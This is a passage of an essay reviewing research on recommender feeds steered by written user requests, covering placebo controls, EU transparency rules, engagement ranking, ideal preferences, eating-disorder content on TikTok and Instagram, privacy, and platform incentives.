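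They also shifted the model's internal representation of the person from romance toward crime until a simple classifier applied to that representation predicted with certainty that the person preferred crime. But the average rank of crime movies moved by at most 0.2 places out of 330. Someone who inspected only the model's internal state would have been as misled as someone who read the profile.

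The original tests ranked only items that each person had already chosen and reviewed, so they didn't reveal the problem. When Mamie and van den Bergh mixed one liked item with 99 the person had never interacted with, the version with item descriptions did no better than chance and much worse than ranking by popularity. They blame the training, which taught the model to predict ratings of items people had picked for themselves and included no examples of a poor match. Training the model to rank chosen items above others might fix this, but they didn't test that on the text profiles.

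Mamie and van den Bergh still conclude that the profiles make recommendations more transparent. That is fair for the input, which anyone can read. But they also say that editing the profile lets people control "how generously they are modeled rather than what they are recommended". The steering test shows that a system can use only readable text and still fail to let people steer it. The test covered only three short, handwritten profiles and one recommender, so other text-based systems may do much better.

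Guo and colleagues describe another recent test, GISTBench, which instead checks whether a person's history supports the interests that a language model infers. A profile could get a perfect score on this test even if the recommender did not use it.

### Can people tell when a control works?

Experiments with fake controls suggest that it is difficult to find out whether a profile works by changing it and watching what happens. *The illusion of control* (2018) reports that people were more satisfied with a feed when it had control settings, whether or not the settings worked. When the feed didn't do what they expected, people often held themselves responsible, even if the control behaved randomly. Someone who asks for fewer disaster videos and keeps seeing them might likewise decide that they worded the request badly.

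Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025), in *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*, tried to find out what causes this effect. They had 762 American adults browse a Twitter feed for 60 seconds. Some had a slider that selected posts by popularity, and others had an identical-looking slider that selected posts at random. The rest had either no slider or a button that only swapped the first two threads.

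The effect on satisfaction nearly disappeared. The researchers estimated that having a setting added about 0.13 points on a seven-point scale, compared with about one point in the earlier work. They suggest that the fake slider was useful in the earlier experiment because people saw only ten posts at a time and could move the slider to see more. People in the new study could keep scrolling instead.

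Less than a third of the people who had a slider used it, which lowered its average effect on satisfaction, so the small effect doesn't show that people recognized the random slider as fake. Among those who used one, the random slider made a high rating for feeling in control about 1.5 times as likely, compared with 1.3 times for the working slider. These estimates are too uncertain to show that the random slider felt better, but they give no sign that the working slider made people feel more in control than the random one did.

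This is a reason to be cautious about self-reports of control, including the favorable ratings for CTRL-Rec. The sliders also gave immediate results, whereas the effect of a typed interest may emerge over days and mix with the effects of everything else the person does. People would probably find it even harder to judge whether it had worked. However, Hsu and colleagues did not test controls over that length of time, and people who use a feed every day might eventually notice that a control does nothing.

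*What happens when social media users take back control?* (Schwarz, 2026) describes a longer but much smaller study of Bonsai, the prototype that builds Bluesky feeds from written descriptions. After someone describes their ideal feed, a language model suggests accounts, hashtags and existing feeds to draw on. The person can edit this list, rank their subjects, and choose whether to favor recent, popular or relevant posts. Fifteen people used Bonsai for an average of 12 days. Most enjoyed being able to shape their feeds, but building one took considerable effort. One of the researchers said participants felt "liberated from the algorithm".

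Bonsai shows people which sources it chose based on what they wrote, so they can catch some misunderstandings before reading any posts. The account doesn't describe a comparison with a fake version, so the participants' sense of freedom doesn't show how well they could judge their influence on the ranking.

An interface can make that judgment easier by previewing the effect of a change. For *The Impact of More Transparent Interfaces on Behavior in Personalized Recommendation*, Schnabel, Amershi and colleagues (2020) built a news site where people could hold the pointer over a "like" button to see how it would change their recommendations. Articles that would be added appeared in yellow, and those that would be removed appeared crossed out in gray. People preferred this design, rated it more transparent and became more selective about what they liked.

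A profile page could do the same for "disaster videos" by showing which upcoming recommendations would disappear if the person removed the entry. People could then run the text half of the swap test on their own feeds. If the preview showed the recommender's real output, they could also recognize a system like the one Mamie and van den Bergh tested, because removing the entry would hardly change the list.

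### Showing the procedure instead of the person

MySky, a feed for Bluesky users, makes a different part of the system visible. *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand* (DiResta and Kramer, 2026) describes MySky's settings panel as showing the whole process in the order it runs. Renée DiResta created MySky with Jonathan Stray, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, and they report more than 60,000 daily users.

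The panel begins with where posts come from. In the example shown, 30% come from accounts the person follows, 20% from posts that those accounts liked, 25% from authors and topics the person has liked, and 25% from popular posts. Raising one share lowers the others. The panel then sets the ranking, with weights of 0.50 each for how engaging and how constructive a post is, plus a separate control for politics. A last stage penalizes repeated authors and topics.

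MySky's panel shows the mix of candidates and the ranking weights. Instagram's profile shows neither, but it does show what the system has inferred about the person, which MySky's sliders don't. A MySky user who sees too many posts about floods can check whether popular posts make up much of the feed and turn that source down. An Instagram user can check whether the profile lists disaster videos as an interest and correct it. Someone would need both kinds of information to understand their feed fully.

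Even MySky's panel doesn't make the ranking entirely clear. A user can see a weight of 0.50 on engagement, but not why a model expects them to like a particular post. The two equally weighted terms may also differ in influence, as in any weighted score. The description comes from MySky's creators, so an outside test would still be useful, though the published settings make one easier to run.

### What EU law requires platforms to disclose

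Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to disclose some of how their recommender systems work. Their terms and conditions must set out the main parameters in plain language, including the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance, and describe any options people have for changing those parameters. If a platform offers several options for ordering content, people must be able to switch between them at any time, directly from the part of the interface that shows the ranked content. Small companies are generally exempt.

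These duties concern how the system works in general. A platform could probably meet them without showing anyone a profile or explaining why a particular flood clip appeared in their feed. Meta's public list of the predictions behind Facebook Reels is general information of this kind. But if written requests are among a feed's main parameters, the duty to explain relative importance arguably requires the platform to explain how it weighs them against behavior, although Article 27 doesn't explicitly require it to publish a number such as *w* or α.

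Article 38 requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU to offer, for each recommender system, at least one option that doesn't rely on profiling. EU data protection law defines profiling as the automated use of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, including their interests and behavior. Letting people read and edit an inferred profile doesn't satisfy Article 38, because the platform is still profiling them.

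A feed built only from what someone types is harder to classify. The platform may not need to infer an interest the person has stated, but it still stores personal data and may use that data to predict what they will like. A feed sorted by time or overall popularity is a safer way to comply. People can also compare such a feed with their usual one to see how much personalization changes their usual one. But if the alternative ignores both their requests and their viewing history, they can't tell which of the two made the difference.

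## Who gains and who is harmed when either signal has priority

A feed sorted by time is also a useful baseline for judging how the usual feed affects people. Twitter (now X) offered both in early 2023. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023; published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues compared the two with a third feed, which they built from what people said they wanted to see.

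### Anger and stated preference on Twitter

The researchers recruited 806 American adults who used Twitter at least a few times a week. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets in each person's engagement-ranked timeline while hiding them from view. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then went through all the tweets in random order, rated the emotions each one expressed and the emotions it made them feel, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, they also rated the partisan leaning, any hostility toward an opposing side, and how the tweet made them feel about each side.

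The table shows how the engagement-ranked tweets differed from the most recent ones. The differences are in standard deviations, which measure how widely ratings vary, and all are statistically significant.

| Measure | Effect of engagement ranking |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader, all tweets | +0.27 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
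| Hostility toward an opposing side | +0.24 |
| Reader's view of the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader's view of their own side | +0.08 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

Engagement ranking showed people angrier political tweets, which they wanted less than the recent ones. Across all tweets, people only slightly preferred the engagement-ranked ones, although Twitter's own experiments had found that this ranking made people spend more time on the site. Engagement ranking also made readers feel slightly happier (+0.12).

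Following angry accounts can't fully explain these differences, because the recent tweets came from accounts people followed. To test whether people would have picked the angrier posts if they could choose tweet by tweet, Milli and her coauthors built a third timeline from the roughly 20 tweets each person had judged. They scored each tweet 1 if the person wanted to see more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they didn't, then took the ten highest, breaking ties at random. This timeline was less angry, partisan and hostile than Twitter's, so engagement ranking had shown people more anger than they would have chosen deliberately.

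The third timeline was less partisan almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other side. Readers got a more pleasant feed, with less hostility toward their own side but about as much toward the other side. The timeline's effect on how readers felt about the two sides did not differ significantly from that of Twitter's ranking.

The researchers treat this part of the study as exploratory. Engagement ranking had selected about half of the available tweets, and readers might have welcomed civil posts from opponents if there had been more of them. The timeline also used people's answers about tweets they had just read, whereas a platform would have to predict those answers. A typed request could narrow a feed much further, because someone who asks for no posts from the other party also rejects the civil ones without seeing them.

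Milli and colleagues also tried breaking ties in favor of tweets without hostility toward an opposing side. This greatly reduced hostility without increasing exposure to the reader's own side. Since only the order of tied tweets changed, the ten selected tweets had the same total preference score as before, so a platform could make such a feed less hostile without going against people's stated preferences.

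It is less clear that either ranking changes people's politics. Participants reported their feelings immediately after reading each tweet, and the researchers cite experiments on Facebook and Instagram that found no significant effects on political animosity over periods of up to three months. The narrowing may not extend to other kinds of groups, since an earlier Facebook study found that ranking by stated preference reduced people's exposure to posts from their own racial or religious group.

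### Ideal preferences and clicks

The Twitter participants said what they wanted to see, which may differ from what they would ideally want. For *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) built separate recommenders for actual and ideal preferences. The study predates feeds that accept written requests, and it remains one of the most direct tests of giving people's ideals priority.

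The researchers first showed 898 people 52 social media posts of news articles. Participants indicated whether they would read each article now or save it for later, then rated how much they "actually" and "ideally" wanted to read it. The researchers trained models to predict both ratings for ten of the articles from people's responses to the other 42. In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants responded to those 42 posts. Each then received a recommendation for one of the remaining ten articles, chosen by their predicted actual preferences, by their predicted ideal preferences or at random.

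The main comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom the actual and ideal models would have picked different articles. If the three groups were about the same size, the models' picks differed for nearly six in ten of the people who got a personalized recommendation. The ideal model was more likely to recommend personal finance tips, while the actual model was more likely to recommend an article about a paternity scandal. Most of the answers below are on a seven-point scale.

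| Outcome | Actual preferences | Ideal preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the recommended article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off after reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt their time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Felt the company had their best interest at heart | 3.43 | 4.00 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |
| Would pay per month | 1.84 | 2.19 |

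People enjoyed recommendations based on their actual preferences more, which benefits someone who wants to relax after work. Recommendations based on ideal preferences left people feeling better off, though their ratings were still slightly below the middle of the scale.

All participants had to read the recommended article, including those who hadn't chosen it. This makes the ratings fairer, but outside an experiment people benefit only from the articles they read. If the lowest rating, 1, meant that reading an article had made someone no better off, the average benefit of reading was 2.20 points for actual-preference articles and 2.91 for ideal-preference ones. Multiplying these by the shares of people who chose to read gives 1.14 and 1.16 points per recommendation. The advantage of ideal-preference articles nearly disappears because fewer people choose to read them.

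A designer could therefore do better by finding worthwhile items that people will also choose. *Recommendation and Temptation* (2024) simulates 50 rounds of movie choices with a model fitted to data from real users. Its method enriched the average user more than ranking by predicted clicks or by ratings alone. The result depends on how well the model describes people's choices, but it suggests that following either signal alone can be worse for users than combining the two.

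Nobody appears to have directly replicated the experiment by Khambatta and colleagues. The participants Kim and colleagues interviewed also found feeds based on stated preferences more satisfying, but there were only 20. *Compass* (2026) tested a system that asks people to reflect on their preferences while they scroll. Its users rated their time as better spent than a comparison group did, but the difference was not significant. The groups were probably small, so the result is weak evidence either way.

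### Distress read as interest

Following the wrong signal can harm some people. *Does TikTok contribute to eating disorders?* (Griffiths, Harris and colleagues, 2024) analyzed 1.03 million videos that TikTok delivered over one month to 42 people with eating disorders, most of them with anorexia, and 49 people without. Those with eating disorders received 146% more appearance-focused videos, 335% more dieting videos, 142% more exercise videos and 4,343% more videos promoting eating disorders than those without, according to figures quoted in *How Social Media Targets Women With Eating Disorders*. The last figure is about 44 times the comparison group's rate, which may have been very low. People whose feeds leaned further toward such videos also had more severe symptoms.

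Likes don't seem to explain the difference, because people with eating disorders were slightly more likely to like dieting videos but much more likely to receive them. *TikTok and Eating Disorders*, a later review by Griffiths, Hondrogiannis and Brittain (2026), interprets this as evidence of a feedback loop driven by passive signals such as watch time. If so, a person who stops pressing "like" but still watches the videos will see little change in their recommendations.

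A small difference in viewing may be enough to start such a loop. *Simulating User Watch-Time to Investigate Bias in YouTube Shorts Recommendations* (2025) found that varying automated viewers' watch times between 3 and 60 seconds had a lasting effect on their recommendations. The study used political topics, so it shows how sensitive YouTube's system can be, but not what YouTube recommends to people with eating disorders.

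In *‘Falling down the rabbit hole’*, Parnell, Hunt and colleagues (2025) interviewed people aged 18 to 25 in Britain who had experienced disordered eating. They analyzed the 17 interviews, all with women, in which participants discussed TikTok's effects on them. Participants described a strong impulse to watch videos they knew were unhelpful. One said, "You know you shouldn't, but you do." Participants also said they then got more of these videos.

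Total viewing time doesn't identify these people. The review reports that participants with eating disorders found it much harder to disengage from TikTok than the comparison group did, although their recorded use was statistically the same. The National Eating Disorders Association, an American nonprofit, found a similar pattern in a survey for its *Social Media Community Report* (2026). People who said social media had triggered their eating disorder thoughts or behaviors spent nearly the same time online as those who reported no such effect, but they were twice as likely to find body-focused content hard to avoid even when they tried. A platform that looked for compulsive use only in very long sessions would miss people like these.

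Meta found a similar difference on Instagram in an internal study of 1,149 teenagers, described in Reuters' *Instagram pushes more 'eating disorder content' to vulnerable teens, finds Meta* (2025). Content related to eating disorders or focused on bodies made up 10.5% of what Instagram showed the 223 who often felt bad about their bodies after using it, compared with 3.3% for the others. Meta's researchers warned that they couldn't establish cause and effect, since teenagers who felt bad might have sought out the material. In NEDA's survey, people who reported being triggered were also more than four times as likely to have joined a private group about dieting or extreme thinness, which gives that possibility some support.

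Research on lasting harm is also inconclusive. In experiments, young women reported lower body satisfaction soon after watching appearance or dieting videos. *Tick‐Tock, the Time Has Come* (Kruger, Pruscino and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 58 articles and found mixed results, mostly from studies that measured people only once. A study that followed 229 Belgian girls for about nine months found no significant effect of TikTok use on body image, but it was too small to rule one out. There is good evidence that vulnerable people get more of this content and feel worse immediately after seeing it, but not that it makes an eating disorder worse over months or years.

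Researchers also know little about how well controls help this group. In their review, Griffiths and his coauthors suggest that pressing "Not Interested", blocking creators or refreshing the feed may help, but say no studies have validated these strategies. The "Not Interested" button worked well for Kaplan's automated accounts, but a person who feels compelled to keep watching may not press it as consistently. One of Parnell's participants said that even when she tried it, the algorithm seemed to be "working against" her, and a respondent to NEDA's survey reported still seeing triggering posts after blocking them.

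### Requests that do harm

Giving requests priority would help people who are trying to avoid harmful videos, but others ask for them. Beat, a British eating disorder charity, notes that seeking out harmful content can be a symptom of the illness. When someone does this, their requests and viewing history both favor the same content, so changing the weight between them won't help, and the platform has to decide whether to refuse the request.

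TikTok already blocks some searches. The company told Michigan Public (2025) that it had blocked results for "#skinnytok", a hashtag associated with unhealthy weight loss, and searches for it now lead to an eating disorder organization. People can get around such blocks by misspelling a term. Ordinary requests are harder to handle. The videos that Parnell's participants found unhelpful included records of what people ate in a day, before-and-after pictures of weight gain, and fitness posts from accounts that claimed to support recovery. Most people could watch these safely, so banning the topics would be excessive.

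A request for help can also lead to harmful material. Parnell and colleagues describe people who began with recovery videos and then received content promoting eating disorders. Kruger and her coauthors cite a girl whose feed was full of videos meant to warn people about anorexia. She said the videos inspired her to restrict her eating. A system could follow a request for "recovery videos" exactly and still harm the person who made it.

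Removing all content about eating disorders would also remove support. Loughborough University's *New research shows social media algorithms can both harm and help people* reports that many people with eating disorders used social media to find body-positive messages and advice on self-compassion, but didn't want the diet advertisements that followed. To serve them, a system would have to identify both whether a video is about eating disorders and how it treats them.

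### What a written request reveals

A written request can reveal more about someone than their viewing does. A person who watches videos about alcoholism may be a student, a worried relative or someone trying to stop drinking. If they write "fewer posts about drinking, I'm six months sober", they make clear which one they are. Requests to avoid a subject can be especially revealing, because the reasons are often personal and painful. EU law gives extra protection to data that reveals a person's health, political opinions, religion or sexual orientation, and a single written sentence can reveal any of these.

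When someone makes a request in a private settings menu, the main risk is what the company does with it. On Threads, "Dear Algo" requests are public posts, so other people can read them too. Connor Hayes, the head of Threads, presents this as a social feature in Engadget's *Your 'dear algo' Threads posts might actually do something soon*, saying that if someone's profile is public, others can see the request, "connect with you about it, or repost it." That may be pleasant for a basketball fan looking for company, but someone who asks to see less about miscarriage would be telling their followers, and potentially everyone else, something they might not have told their family.

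Instagram says that a Threads profile's privacy settings determine who can see its posts. PhoneArena's *Threads users in the US can now ask Dear Algo* reports that people can delete a request before it expires. Anyone who has already read the request may still remember it. Dear Algo users must therefore choose between keeping a sensitive wish private and having the feed act on it.

Written requests don't have to be public, since Instagram accepts them in its settings. Abandoning them wouldn't protect people's privacy very well, because platforms already infer sensitive interests from what people view. With written requests, people can at least see and delete what they wrote.

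### People who never open the settings

The comparison group for Compass had controls outside the feed, and one participant in it forgot the system existed, describing it as "out of sight, out of mind." Few people use such controls, so a platform that relied on them to prevent harm would leave most of its users unprotected.

The people left out may also be the ones who most need help. Someone who keeps watching flood clips out of fear has to stop, decide that the recommendations don't reflect what they want, find the setting and describe the problem in words. A teenager who doesn't yet recognize their eating disorder has no reason to ask for fewer dieting videos. A company that responds to complaints by pointing to a text box makes these users responsible for a problem its own ranking helped create. People may accept that responsibility too readily, since participants in earlier experiments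 often blamed themselves when a control didn't work.

Parnell and her coauthors conclude that platforms should take more responsibility for what their algorithms do and also improve the controls. One way to do this is to ask people about their preferences while they scroll. With such prompts, content that *Compass* users had asked to see more of made up 49.3% of their feeds, compared with 20.3% in the comparison group. But the two groups did not differ significantly in how much they saw of what they had asked to avoid, so people who mainly want to avoid something would gain less from the prompts.

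### Whether platforms have reason to ignore requests

The vast majority of social media revenue comes from advertising, according to ProMarket's *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (2025), so platforms earn more when people see more ads. Following users' requests closely may reduce viewing, which gives platforms a possible reason to offer a control but give it little weight. The control can still improve a company's reputation and answer regulators' complaints, and users can't see how much weight their requests receive.

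Several findings support parts of this argument. Khambatta and colleagues expect companies to resist ideal recommendations because they lowered the share of people who chose the recommended article from 52% to 40%. On Instagram, people spent 10% less time on each video that matched a declared interest than on other recommendations. Young adults in Kim and colleagues' study also attributed the gap between their values and their feeds to platforms' incentives, although they could not know how companies set the weights.

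Khambatta's study gives limited support to the usual reply that people who are satisfied with a feed will come back more often. Participants who received ideal recommendations were more willing to use the service again, but only by 0.18 points on a seven-point scale, and the study measured what they said they would do, not whether they returned. They were also willing to pay 19% more per month, which would matter to a subscription service, but a platform funded by ads earns nothing from that unless people also use the platform more.

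Experiments on feeds also support the reply. In the long tests at YouTube and Facebook, content quality eventually improved use, which shows that a short-term loss of engagement can reverse. Northwestern University's *Researchers found that diversifying social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026) describes a two-month experiment with a feed that reduced the influence of extreme and very frequent posters. People saw less toxic content and enjoyed the platform just as much. These experiments didn't involve following users' requests, but the Compass test did. The content people asked for made up 49.3% of their feeds and 58.7% of their watch time. They evidently didn't find it dull, though they had just been thinking about what they wanted to watch.

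How much viewing time a platform could lose depends on what people ask for. Suppose requested topics fill a tenth of someone's feed and the person spends 10% less time per video on them, as on Instagram. Their total viewing time falls by 1% for the same number of videos, and visiting about 1% more often makes up the loss. If only 3% of users make such requests, the loss across the platform is about 0.03% even without extra visits. A company has little reason to undermine requests like these, and Instagram's reserved positions and dedicated searches suggest Meta is trying to fulfill them.

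A platform can lose more viewing time by following a request to remove something. If disaster clips account for 30% of a person's viewing time and the person watches their replacements for half as long, total viewing falls by 15%. The person would have to visit about 18% more often to make up for it. The platform therefore has the strongest incentive to give a request little weight when someone wants to escape content they find hard to resist, which may also be when following the request would help them most.

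Compass was less successful at removing content than at adding it, but it was a research system with no advertising to protect. Language models have trouble with requests to avoid a topic. If a request only adjusts ranking scores and doesn't filter items out, it is least effective against highly engaging items, whatever the operator's motives. Weak suppression on a commercial feed is therefore consistent with the incentive argument but doesn't show that the company intended it.
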